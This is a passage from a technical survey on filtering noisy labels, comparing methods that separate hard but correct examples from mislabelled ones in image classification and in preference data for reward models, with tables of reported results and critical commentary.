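At 800 examples, the clean ratio and overall coverage both look good, but selection discards two thirds of the hard but correct examples. Loosening the cut-off doesn't help, because it lets in two wrongly labelled examples for every hard one it recovers. Separating the hard examples from the wrongly labelled ones would require a different score.

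### Measuring hardness and noise separately

To measure the coverage of hard examples, an experimenter has to know which examples are hard. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, made images hard on purpose. They started from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and gave each class one of five levels of hardness and one of five levels of label noise. At the highest noise level, each label had a 40 percent chance of being redrawn at random. Over the whole dataset, about 20 percent of the labels were wrong. They built three versions, each with a different source of hardness:

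- Imbalance: each step up in hardness halves the number of images in a class, so the hardest classes have a sixteenth as many images as the easiest.
- Diversification: all classes have the same number of images, but the easy ones consist of a few photographs plus altered copies, such as rotated or flipped ones. The hardest classes contain only distinct photographs.
- Closeness to the decision boundary: small changes to the pixels push an image towards another class, as judged by a separate and accurate network. Forouzesh and Thiran dropped any image that this network then assigned to a different class.

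The correctly labelled images at the highest level of hardness counted as the hard examples.

Loss rose with both hardness and noise in all three versions. The other existing scores had the same defect for at least one kind of hardness. These included the loss summed over training, the area under the margin, and what Forouzesh and Thiran call accuracy over training, the share of epochs in which the network predicts the given label. Averaging over epochs makes a score steadier, but a hard example, like a mislabeled one, can have a high loss in most epochs.

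Forouzesh and Thiran's own score uses the network's features, the list of numbers that represents an image just before the final layer. It averages the features of all images labelled "dog" and measures each image's distance from that average, the class centre. During training, the features of hard dogs move closer to those of other dogs, whereas a cat labelled "dog" still looks like a cat and need not move closer. The score uses the distance at the point when training accuracy first reaches 50 percent, which is when Forouzesh and Thiran saw the largest difference between hard and mislabelled images. The distance rose with noise but not with hardness.

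The distance is less effective at identifying easy examples, so the method combines it with accuracy over training and fits a mixture of three Gaussians to the two scores. It then discards the cluster with low accuracy and a large distance. With only two clusters, many hard images ended up in the same cluster as mislabelled ones.

The first number in each cell below is the share of wrong labels the method removed, and the second is the share of hard examples it kept. The sixth method, an earlier one, combines prediction error with a different distance to the class centre.

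| Method | Imbalance | Diversification | Decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, cut at the median | 69% / 3% | 73% / 38% | 82% / 46% |
| Accuracy over training, cut at the median | 88% / 0.3% | 90% / 41% | 99% / 59% |
| Area under the margin, cut at the median | 86% / 0.1% | 90% / 37% | 99% / 51% |
| Loss, mixture | 10% / 57% | 34% / 66% | 22% / 79% |
| Summed loss, mixture | 52% / 12% | 63% / 69% | 97% / 70% |
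| Earlier distance method, mixture | 30% / 73% | 41% / 50% | 38% / 67% |
| New distance method, mixture | 46% / 61% | 43% / 68% | 68% / 77% |

The first three methods discard about half of the data although only a fifth of the labels are wrong, so they would lose many hard examples even if they chose at random. A fairer test compares the share of hard examples they keep with the share of all correct labels they keep, which can be calculated from the sizes and clean ratios of the kept sets. The area under the margin kept 0.1 percent of hard examples and 59 percent of all correct labels with imbalance, 37 and 60 percent with diversification, and 51 and 62 percent near the decision boundary. Hard examples disappeared almost completely only in the rare classes. The mixture fitted to the loss was more lenient, discarding just 6 percent of the imbalanced dataset, but it still lost 43 percent of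 the hard examples and removed only a tenth of the wrong labels.

The exact figures are less certain than they appear, because a second table in the paper, also for the imbalanced dataset, gives the share of hard examples kept by the earlier distance method as 19 percent, not 73 percent. For the new method, it gives 58 percent of wrong labels removed and 47 percent of hard examples kept. The second table also has the cleanest test of the new distance, comparing it with the old one using three clusters and accuracy over training in both cases. Switching to the new distance raised the share of hard examples kept from 1 to 47 percent, but lowered the share of wrong labels removed from 69 to 58 percent.

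Forouzesh and Thiran then trained a new network on each kept set. On the imbalanced dataset, the set chosen by area under the margin was 95 percent clean and gave 23.9 percent accuracy on new images. The set chosen by the earlier distance method was only 77 percent clean, worse than the unfiltered data, but gave 32.1 percent. The new method reached 34.9 percent. The test set had the same number of images in every class, so errors on rare classes lowered accuracy as much as errors on common ones. When the hard examples were those near the decision boundary, the summed loss did best, with 50.7 percent against 49.8 percent for the new method. It kept fewer hard examples but removed nearly all the wrong labels.

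Results on human label errors are mixed. On CIFAR-10N, which pairs the CIFAR-10 images with crowdworkers' labels, the new method reached 89.9 percent accuracy, compared with 85.9 percent for the mixture fitted to the loss. Some of that difference may come from keeping more images, because the loss-based method discarded 46 percent of the data when only about 9 percent of the labels are wrong. On ANIMAL-10N, the new method scored 83.1 percent and the loss-based method 83.0 percent.

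Features contain information that the loss lacks. *Robust Noisy Label Learning via Two-Stream Sample Distillation* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared selection by loss with selection by features and found that, with 80 percent noise, the two could disagree on 20 percent of a 50,000-image dataset. Its method accepts the result where the two agree and trains a separate classifier to judge the remaining images.

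### Confidence bounds on the loss

Xia and colleagues keep the loss as the score but correct for how rarely an example has been selected. They borrow from the study of exploration, in which a program sometimes tries an option because it has little evidence about it. Their method runs inside Co-teaching and changes only the ranking. In one of its two versions, it averages an example's losses over a window of recent epochs, leaves out outliers and subtracts a bonus:

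score = average loss − C · √(log(4t) / n)

Here t is the length of the window, n is the number of times the filter selected the example in that window, and C collects the terms that do not depend on n. The examples with the lowest scores go into training.

Suppose t is 10 and C is 0.2. An example with an average loss of 1.0 that the filter selected all ten times gets a bonus of 0.12 and a score of 0.88. An example with an average loss of 1.2 that the filter selected once gets a bonus of 0.38 and a score of 0.82, so it ranks ahead of the first. If the second example's label is correct, training on it should lower its loss, so the filter can keep selecting it without the bonus. The loss on a wrong label falls more slowly. Since the bonus also favours wrong labels that the filter has rarely selected, Xia and colleagues start with a small C and tune it on held-out noisy data.

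They tested the method on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, after cutting five of the ten classes to 1 percent of their size. Those classes then made up about 1 percent of the data. With 10 percent noise on MNIST, the rare classes made up 0.09 percent of the examples that Co-teaching selected and 0.60 percent of those that the new method selected, so they remained underrepresented even with the bonus. The new method's accuracy on unseen images was nearly 30 points higher than that of the other methods on MNIST and about 5 points higher on Fashion-MNIST.

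The bonus also helped on balanced data when the errors followed a pattern. On the full Fashion-MNIST, with 40 percent of labels in some classes changed to a similar class, Co-teaching reached 68.1 percent accuracy. Robust averaging of the losses raised this to 72.9 percent, the bonus alone raised it to 81.0 percent, and the full method, which combines them, raised it to 83.1 percent. With 20 percent symmetric noise, the full method gained less than a point. In a single run on Clothing1M, it scored 71.4 percent, compared with 69.4 percent for Co-teaching.

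*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) later compared the confidence bound with ordinary Co-teaching and found no general advantage. Across eight settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes are balanced, average accuracy was 75.8 percent with the confidence bound and 76.0 percent with ordinary Co-teaching. The bound's clearest benefit is therefore on data with very rare classes, which these settings did not include.

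### Confidence tracking

Pan, Wei and colleagues look at the direction in which the network's predictions move. Because correct labels dominate the updates early in training, the probability of an image's true class tends to rise faster than that of any other class, even if it rises slowly. For a hard photograph of a dog, the probability of "dog" rises fastest even while the photograph's loss is still high, whereas for a cat labelled "dog", the probability of "cat" rises faster than that of "dog".

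For an example with the given label y, the method records a gap for every other class c after each epoch t:

d_c(t) = p_y(t) − p_c(t)

It then checks whether each gap is rising, using the Mann-Kendall test, a standard test for trends. The test compares every pair of epochs and counts how often the later value is larger. Pan, Wei and colleagues set the significance level at 0.01, which after 30 epochs requires the later gap to be larger in at least 284 of the 435 pairs. An example passes only if its gaps to all other classes pass.

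The area under the margin also compares the given label with the other labels, but it averages the gap between them over training. A gap that climbs from −0.6 to −0.1 has a negative average even though it is clearly rising, so filtering on the average can discard an example that filtering on the trend would keep.

Confidence tracking supplements another filter. The network trains on every example that either method accepts, so tracking can bring back hard examples that the first filter rejected but cannot remove wrong labels that it accepted. Pan, Wei and colleagues added confidence tracking to four filters. The table gives coverage of correct labels on CIFAR-100, averaged over four kinds of noise, and accuracy averaged over all eight settings. FINE selects examples by their features. DIST sets a threshold for each example based on the network's past confidence in its predictions for that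 example.

| Filter | Coverage alone | Coverage with tracking | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture fitted to the loss | 69.3% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.5% |
| FINE | 86.1% | 93.1% | 71.7% | 74.1% |
| Area under the margin | 84.1% | 85.6% | 76.9% | 77.6% |
| DIST | 84.8% | 90.3% | 77.9% | 78.5% |

Pan, Wei and colleagues report that tracking generally preserved the clean ratio. Most of the accuracy gains occurred under structured noise. When 40 percent of CIFAR-100 labels were changed to a similar class, tracking raised the accuracy of the loss-based mixture from 65.3 to 68.8 percent. With crowdworkers' labels, tracking raised it from 60.2 to 62.7 percent. The gains were smaller under symmetric noise, where the loss already separates correct from wrong labels fairly well.

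Large gains in coverage can bring only small gains in accuracy, as the first row of the table shows. Pan, Wei and colleagues found even smaller gains when they added tracking to DivideMix, which already reuses the images it rejects. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on ImageNet test images after training on WebVision, and by 0.2 points on Food-101N.

Tracking, like the small-loss criterion, depends on early learning. Once a network begins to memorise wrong labels, their probabilities rise fastest and the test would accept them. Pan, Wei and colleagues found that filtering during training prevents this for most of the run. They also warn that a model may fit the noisy labels within the first few epochs, in which case the method has to collect predictions more than once per epoch, which takes more computation.

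### When losing hard examples matters

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to keep hard but correct examples. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as bird photographs that differ in species, viewpoint and background. A few subpopulations are common and very many are rare (a long tail), so some appear exactly once in a dataset. If the rest of the data gives no clue to the label of that one example, the network can fit it only by memorising it.

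If a subpopulation's frequency is around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, similar cases will appear among new images often enough to make memorising an example from it useful. If the subpopulation is far rarer, the example is an outlier and memorising it gains almost nothing. A learner cannot tell from a single example how common its subpopulation is, so Feldman concludes that it has to memorise the outliers too, or it will miss the useful cases.

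The cost of refusing has a lower bound:

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ · (number of single examples not fitted)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared once in the data. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 percent of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15 percent, and a learner that only guesses on these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher. The bound covers any learning procedure, including one that filters the data first.

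The argument still holds with some label noise. Fitting an example that has no similar ones in the data is still the best choice if its given label is more likely to be right than any other label, but the benefit of fitting it is multiplied by κ, the probability that the given label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. With two possible labels and a 20 percent chance of error, κ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so more than half of the benefit remains. When a wrong label appears in a well-populated group, the other examples reveal the correct answer, and memorising the error can do harm. By this reasoning, a filter has good reason to discard an example when many similar examples contradict its label, but little reason when the example has a high loss only because nothing resembles it.

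Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They measured memorisation as the increase in the probability that a network predicts an example's label when that example is included in its training data. To estimate this for every ImageNet image, they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 percent of the data. About 32 percent of the images scored 0.3 or more, and these were a mixture of unusual images, outliers and wrong labels. Removing them all lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random set of the same size.

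That is a modest difference, though the memorised set included wrong labels whose removal should have helped. Feldman and Zhang also looked for individual training images that clearly improved the prediction on a particular test image. They found at least one for 1,462 ImageNet test images, or 2.9 percent of the test set, and exactly one for 1,298 of these. In most of these pairs, the training and test images looked alike.

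*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to check the argument on language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts the results as support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of features. However, the survey warns that memorisation may hurt when the noise rate is high, and says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, adds that many memorised examples have no significant effect on any test example.

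Discarding hard examples should reduce accuracy only slightly when similar ones remain. Feldman and Zhang found that memorisation matters much less on MNIST, where the images vary little and each class has many examples. This fits Han and colleagues' result that discarding more MNIST images than the noise rate improved accuracy. Feldman also proves that the drop in accuracy is negligible when every subpopulation is either common or far rarer than 1/n, because nearly all examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation are then outliers.

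Losing ambiguous examples also does little harm, since κ is close to zero when two labels are almost equally likely to be right. Some of Clothing1M's categories overlap, such as "sweater" and "knitwear". Pan, Wei and colleagues examined test images on which DivideMix matched the official label and their own version did not, and found that both answers were correct for some of them.

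## How preference data are filtered, and what it gains

A preference pair has only two possible labels, which makes most methods from image classification simpler to apply. The loss of a pair depends only on its margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Ranking pairs by loss is therefore equivalent to ranking them by margin, and the small-loss criterion keeps the pairs with the largest margins.

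Margin and loss can rank pairs differently once they are averaged over training. If a pair's margin is 4 after one epoch and −4 after the next, its average margin is 0 and its average loss is 2.02. A pair with a margin of 0 both times has the same average margin but an average loss of 0.69. A filter on average loss is therefore more likely to remove a pair whose margin swings than a steady pair with the same average margin.

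Other ideas need more adjustment for preference pairs. Comparing losses only within a class helps when image classes have different error rates, but pairs have no such classes, so a developer would have to group them by kind of prompt instead. DivideMix discards a suspect label and guesses a new one, but a pair has only two possible labels, so changing the label means swapping which response is preferred. Confident learning scores each label with a network that has not trained on it, and language model developers can often get the same protection from a reward model that someone else trained on other data.

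### Co-teaching with two reward models

Collaborative Reward Modeling, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose in *Two Minds Better Than One*, is Co-teaching with two reward models and a sorted dataset. Before building it, they tested whether low loss identifies useful pairs. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF for several epochs and picked out the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss, the half with the highest, and the half whose loss varied most, which overlaps with the other two. They then trained a new reward model on each half and used it to train a language model. GPT-4 judged the results on helpfulness prompts:

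| Pairs used for the reward model | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 40.7% | 21.6% |
| Full dataset | 32.0% | 25.0% |
| Highest average loss | 20.3% | 30.0% |
| Most variable loss | 25.3% | 47.4% |

Using half of the data thus gave a better result than using all of it. A cut at the median puts half of the pairs in the high-loss group whatever the noise rate, so this result does not mean that the other half was mislabelled.

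The full method trains two reward models, r_φ and r_ψ, as follows:

1. At the start of each epoch, sort all pairs by their margin under one of the two models, from largest to smallest.
2. For each batch, compute the loss of every pair under both models. Each model selects the share λ of the batch with the lowest loss.
3. Update r_φ on the pairs that r_ψ selected, and r_ψ on the pairs that r_φ selected.

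The share of pairs kept from each batch is λ = 1 − η. Co-teaching starts by keeping everything and lowers the share over several epochs, but here λ is fixed from the first batch, and training lasts only two epochs. Zhang and colleagues set η to 0.2 when they swapped 0 or 20 percent of the labels, and to 0.3 when they swapped 40 percent. With a batch of 64 pairs and η at 0.2, each model trains on about 51. After training, the developer keeps whichever model does better on held-out data.

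Sorting limits how many errors the filter can remove. Co-teaching draws its batches at random, so the highest-loss examples in a batch are roughly those with the highest losses in the dataset. If the batches follow the sorted order instead, the last ones contain mostly low-margin pairs, and the filter still keeps 80 percent of them. With 20 percent of labels swapped and a perfect ranking, the last fifth of the batches would contain only swapped pairs, and the kept data would be exactly as noisy as the original. Real margins rank pairs imperfectly and change during the epoch, so selection within a batch can still remove some errors.

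The next table gives each model's accuracy after ordinary training, then after the new method. Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. All models have about 3 billion parameters. RewardBench is a separate collection of test pairs on chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training data | Test data | No labels swapped | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
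|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | 68.1 → 72.4 | 66.5 → 70.4 | 60.0 → 61.1 |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5 → 77.6 | 65.8 → 76.2 | 64.4 → 74.4 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 72.6 → 73.6 | 67.3 → 71.7 | 62.6 → 64.1 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8 → 74.6 | 70.2 → 74.0 | 66.5 → 72.1 |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.9 → 86.2 | 69.4 → 78.8 | 60.6 → 69.4 |

The paper's method gained 11.1 points on RewardBench with the original HH-RLHF labels and 9.94 points, the paper's headline figure, with 40 percent of them swapped. The swaps lowered the ordinary reward model's score by only 2.1 points. Most of the improvement therefore has little to do with the artificial errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method removes unreliable pairs already present in the original data. The results on Skywork-Reward look more like recovery from noise, with gains of 2.3 points without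 swaps and about 9 points with them.

The 72.4 percent accuracy on HH-RLHF's own test set also implies that at most about 28 percent of the dataset's labels are random errors, a tighter limit than the earlier one.

Removing parts of the method shows where the gain on RewardBench comes from. These models trained on HH-RLHF:

| Variant | No labels swapped | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
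| Ordinary training | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Sorted order, no filtering | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Exchanged selections, no sorting | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Both | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

The third variant is close to plain Co-teaching and gained about 8 points over ordinary training. Sorting alone gained about 7 points without discarding any pairs. Zhang and colleagues explain sorting as a way to keep the two models at the same level, but that cannot explain why it helps a single model. A single model that filtered its own batches did worse than every other variant except ordinary training.

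The second model also requires extra computation, but that alone does not explain the gain. Combining two independently trained reward models reached only 68.8 percent. Two collaborating 3-billion-parameter Qwen models reached 77.2 percent, while a single 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 73.0 percent with a similar amount of training computation.

The best share to discard differed from the noise rate. With 20 percent of labels swapped, discarding 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of each batch gave accuracies of 77.1, 76.2, 77.2 and 71.5 percent, so any share up to 30 percent worked about equally well. With 40 percent swapped, the same four settings gave 69.8, 73.6, 74.4 and 69.8 percent, so the best share was below the noise rate. On MNIST, by contrast, Han and colleagues did best by discarding more than the noise rate. For real data, Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the noise rate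 by having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5 percent of the pairs.

When labels are swapped artificially, researchers can check whether the pairs with high loss are the swapped ones. With 40 percent of labels swapped, Zhang and colleagues examined the 40 percent of pairs with the highest loss. Under ordinary training, 78 percent of these pairs were swapped, so the loss of an ordinary reward model already identifies most random swaps. Their method raised the share to 83 percent. If a developer discarded exactly these pairs and counted every unswapped label as correct, the clean ratio and the coverage would both be 85 percent with ordinary training and 89 percent with the new method.

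The results behind these averages are uneven. With 40 percent of the labels in the Skywork-Reward training data swapped, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs from 61.5 to 78.6 percent but lowered it on the difficult chat pairs from 59.0 to 54.2 percent. On two other benchmarks, RMB and RM-Bench, overall gains ranged from 1.3 to 6.4 points.

A better reward model matters only if it leads to a better language model. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model without added errors and another with 30 percent of labels swapped, then used each to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The language model won 74.3 percent of its comparisons when trained with the first reward model and 48.7 percent when trained with the second. The filter also works with DPO, where two language models select pairs for each other by their DPO margins. With ties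 counted as half a win, this version's win rate averaged 76.3 percent over nine combinations of task and noise level, compared with 71.6 percent for the best competing method, which changes the loss instead of discarding pairs.

### Classification methods on single responses

Co-teaching did much worse when Pan and colleagues tested fifteen methods from the noisy-label literature on reward modelling. Their task is simpler than learning from pairs. Each example is a prompt with one response and a score, such as a helpfulness rating from 0 to 4. They split the scores into "high" and "low" (at the mean according to the main text, at the median according to the appendix), flipped 20 percent of the training labels in each class, and left the test labels unchanged.

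An existing reward model turned each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which stayed fixed. Only a small three-layer network on top of the embeddings learned from the noisy labels. The next table gives R², the share of the variation in the test labels that the predictions explain. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
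|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| F-correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| Confidence bound on the loss | 0.178 | 0.435 | 0.673 |
| Robust DivideMix | 0.263 | 0.451 | 0.731 |
| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

All fifteen methods beat ordinary training on all three datasets. Co-teaching gained only 0.02 to 0.03, while ILDE, the best of the existing methods, gained 0.06 to 0.19. ILDE smooths the labels according to how the classes relate and discards no data. SelectiveRM is Pan and colleagues' own method.

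The HelpSteer test is harder than its 20 percent noise rate suggests. If the test targets are the two labels coded as 0 and 1, the reported errors and R² values imply that the rarer label covers only about 10 percent of the data. If the training data have the same balance, swapping 20 percent of each label leaves 8 percent of all examples correctly labelled with the rarer label and wrongly gives that label to another 18 percent. More than two thirds of the examples with that label are then mislabelled.

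Cautious predictions also lower R². When 20 percent of labels are swapped, the ideal prediction under ordinary training is 0.8 for a response that is truly high and 0.2 for one that is truly low. A model that made these predictions would rank every high response above every low one, but its R² on HelpSteer would be only about 0.56. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect more confident predictions rather than better ranking, and reinforcement learning mostly needs a reward model to rank responses well. Pan and colleagues compare the methods by squared error, absolute error and R², none of which measures ranking directly.

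These results may not predict how the methods would perform in a full reward model. A small network on fixed embeddings has less capacity to memorise errors than a fully fine-tuned language model. The swaps were also class-dependent, although Pan and colleagues designed their method for instance-dependent noise.

### Partial optimal transport

SelectiveRM judges a label by whether it fits the predictions for similar responses as well as the prediction for the response itself. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost. One set contains the responses with their given labels, and the other contains the same responses with the model's predictions. The cost of matching label i to prediction j is

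C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j)

Here z_i and z_j are the embeddings of the two responses, r_i is the given label, r̂_j is the prediction, and ℓ is the usual classification loss. The formula gives a match a low value only when the two responses are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.

Suppose a good response is wrongly labelled "low", and the model gives it and all similar responses a 0.9 probability of "high". Matching the label to any of these predictions gives a total (loss plus squared distance) of at least −log 0.1, or 2.3. Elsewhere in the dataset, the model predicts "low" for a response with a probability of 0.9, so the loss is only 0.1, but if the squared distance to that response is 5, the total is 5.1. The wrong label's total is therefore at least 2.3, compared with 0.1 for a correct label that the model predicts with a probability of 0.9.

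Full optimal transport has to match every label, including the wrong ones. The partial version matches only a share κ of the total weight. With N examples, T_ij is the weight that the matching puts on label i and prediction j, and the method solves

minimise Σ C_ij T_ij, where Σ T_ij = κ

subject to the limit that no label and no prediction receives more than 1/N in total. The labels that are most expensive to match get no weight. The reward model then trains on the weighted loss Σ T_ij ℓ(r_i, r̂_j), and the method solves the matching again with the new predictions. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus the noise rate that Cleanlab estimates, and performance was best near the true value.

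This relaxes the small-loss criterion. A response is at distance zero from itself, so a label that fits the model's prediction for that response is always easy to match. A label that does not fit that prediction can still be kept if it fits the prediction for a close neighbour, which should help some hard but correct examples. It does not help a response that the model gets wrong and that resembles no other.

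Removing each part in turn shows that discarding data (partial transport) matters more than comparing it with its neighbours (the distance term). On HelpSteer, full transport without the distance term reached an R² of 0.123. Adding the distance term raised this to 0.259, switching to partial transport instead raised it to 0.279, and doing both raised it to 0.308. On the other two datasets, adding the distance term to partial transport raised R² by 0.01 to 0.02.

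Pan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the model's loss against the true labels. For the set S of examples that the matching keeps, the bound is

true loss on S ≤ partial transport cost + noise remaining in S

The theorem does not cover the examples outside S, so it would still hold if the method discarded every difficult one. The proof assumes a symmetric, bounded loss, but the cross-entropy loss used in the experiments is neither.

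The benefit to language models was modest. Pan and colleagues used several of these reward models for reinforcement learning and had another language model judge whether answers to harmful requests were safe. With Qwen2.5-7B, SelectiveRM raised safety scores on three benchmarks by 1.8, 5.1 and 2.6 percentage points compared with ordinary reward model training. With LLaMA2-7B, the gains were 1.2, 3.6 and 1.3 points.

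### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

Most developers do not control how noisy their labels are, so they need to know what filtering gains on data as it comes. PrefCleanBench, the benchmark that Yeh and Li present in *Clean First, Align Later*, applies 13 cleaning methods to four datasets without adding errors. The methods use five kinds of score:

- Judge: GPT-4o scores both responses, and a pair is suspect if the rejected one scores higher.
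- Reward gap: eight reward models train on the dataset with different random seeds. The pairs with the smallest average margin are suspect.
- Votes: six public reward models compare the two responses. A pair is suspect if all six, or more than half, prefer the rejected one.
- Prompt tags: a language model tags each prompt by topic and intent. The method keeps 6,000 prompts, favouring either those with many tags (complexity) or those with tags not yet in the selection (diversity).
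- Instruction-following difficulty (IFD): this is the perplexity of a response given the prompt, divided by its perplexity without the prompt. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so a ratio above 1 means that the prompt does not help to predict the response. One version scores the chosen response, and the other compares the two responses.

The reward gap comes closest to the small-loss criterion. Wang and colleagues proposed it in 2024 after finding many pairs with negative margins in a preference dataset. Averaging the gap over eight models reduces the effect of chance in any one model. But because all eight train on the same labels, they can still all learn the same error if it is consistent across the dataset.

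For each cleaned dataset, Yeh and Li trained the language model Llama3-8B on the chosen responses and then on the pairs with DPO. A gold reward model scored the resulting model's answers. The table gives the average score, which is comparable only within a column:

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
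| Judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Judge, swap | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, swap | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, swap | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, swap | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
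| Prompt complexity | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Prompt diversity | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| IFD of chosen response, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| IFD difference, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| IFD difference, swap | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Cleaning lowered the average reward in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. UltraFeedback gained least, and ten of the thirteen methods made its result worse. Only removal by majority vote raised the reward on all four datasets.

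Removing suspect pairs beat swapping their labels in 16 of 20 direct comparisons, and swapping was worse than no cleaning in 17 of 20 cases. Swapping fixes a pair only when the annotator mislabeled it. It doesn't help with pairs with two harmful responses or with the poor prompts that Yeh and Li found among the flagged pairs. If the label was already correct, swapping makes it wrong, whereas removal only loses the pair. In this benchmark, swapping also turns the formerly rejected response into an example for the language model to imitate in the first stage of training.

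Yeh and Li conclude that several judges work better than one. They compared the pairs on which GPT-4o and the majority vote disagreed and found that most contained two responses of similar quality, often both with harmful suggestions. They argue that GPT-4o has to pick one response and so keeps such a pair about half the time, while the six reward models split their votes, which makes removal more likely. The voting rule doesn't support this explanation, because removal takes at least four of the six votes. If each model votes at random, that happens 34 percent of the time, less often than with a single judge.

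A simpler explanation is that the committee consists of better judges. Its six members are specialised reward models that scored between 90 and 95 on RewardBench, and Yeh and Li did not test any of them alone. The gold reward model may also favour the same answers as the committee, since all are reward models built for similar benchmarks. But GPT-4o both cleaned data and judged the final answers, using the same prompt, and its cleaned data did not rank first.

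Some results are hard to attribute to data quality. The majority vote removes every pair that the unanimous vote removes, plus others. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the smaller set cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing the larger set raised it to 8.48. Two other gold reward models gave the same order, so the language models did differ. But Yeh and Li report one result per setting, without repeated training runs, and chance differences between runs may be large.

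The reward gap results show similar jumps when the share of removed pairs changes:

| Dataset | None removed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.14 | 5.93 | 6.33 | 6.06 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 3.73 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.00 | 6.48 | 5.88 | 5.87 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 6.53 | 6.40 | 6.54 |

On UltraFeedback, every further cut lowered the reward. The other rows show no steady trend. Yeh and Li put the best share to remove between 20 and 30 percent, in line with estimates of the noise in Anthropic-HH. They ran the same test with the IFD difference, for a total of eight combinations of method and dataset. Average reward peaked at 10 percent in four of them, at 20 or 30 percent in three and at 40 percent in one. The main table also gives these methods an advantage over the voting methods, because it reports the best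 result from the four shares, while the voting methods have no such setting to tune.

The results for prompt tags show that a method can raise the reward without finding wrong labels, since neither version looks at the labels. On Anthropic-HH, training on only 6,000 prompts, about 4 percent of the training data if each prompt has one pair, raised the reward from 6.00 to at least 6.72. Discarding most of the correct labels evidently did little harm there, and the choice of prompts mattered more than the amount of data.

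Yeh and Li also report a win-tie rate, the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rated the cleaned model's answer at least as good as the uncleaned model's. It exceeded 50 percent in 45 of the 52 cases, including many in which the average reward fell. Ties count in favour of cleaning, so the break-even point is above 50 percent. If two equally good models tied on 30 percent of prompts, each would win 35 percent, and the win-tie rate would be 65 percent.

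Win-tie rate and average reward can conflict sharply. When Yeh and Li replaced DPO with CPO, a related training method, removal by majority vote had a win-tie rate of 70.5 percent on HelpSteer2, but the average reward fell from 6.92 to 4.31.

Majority-vote removal otherwise worked well with other training methods, raising the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of eight methods and the four datasets. One of these methods, rDPO, gained on every dataset even though its loss already allows for wrong labels. With five language models trained by DPO, removal raised the reward in 15 of 20 cases. It raised the reward for every model on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, and all five failures were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. The benefit therefore seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model or the training method.

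The benchmark cannot measure coverage, so a filter that discarded every difficult but correctly labelled pair could still raise the average reward if most test prompts were easy.

### Filtering in practice

Money and computing time are minor obstacles to cleaning public datasets. Yeh and Li estimate that judging all of Anthropic-HH with GPT-4o costs about $350. The six-model vote takes less than six hours on four H200 GPUs, and computing the reward gap takes less than sixteen, mostly to train the eight models.

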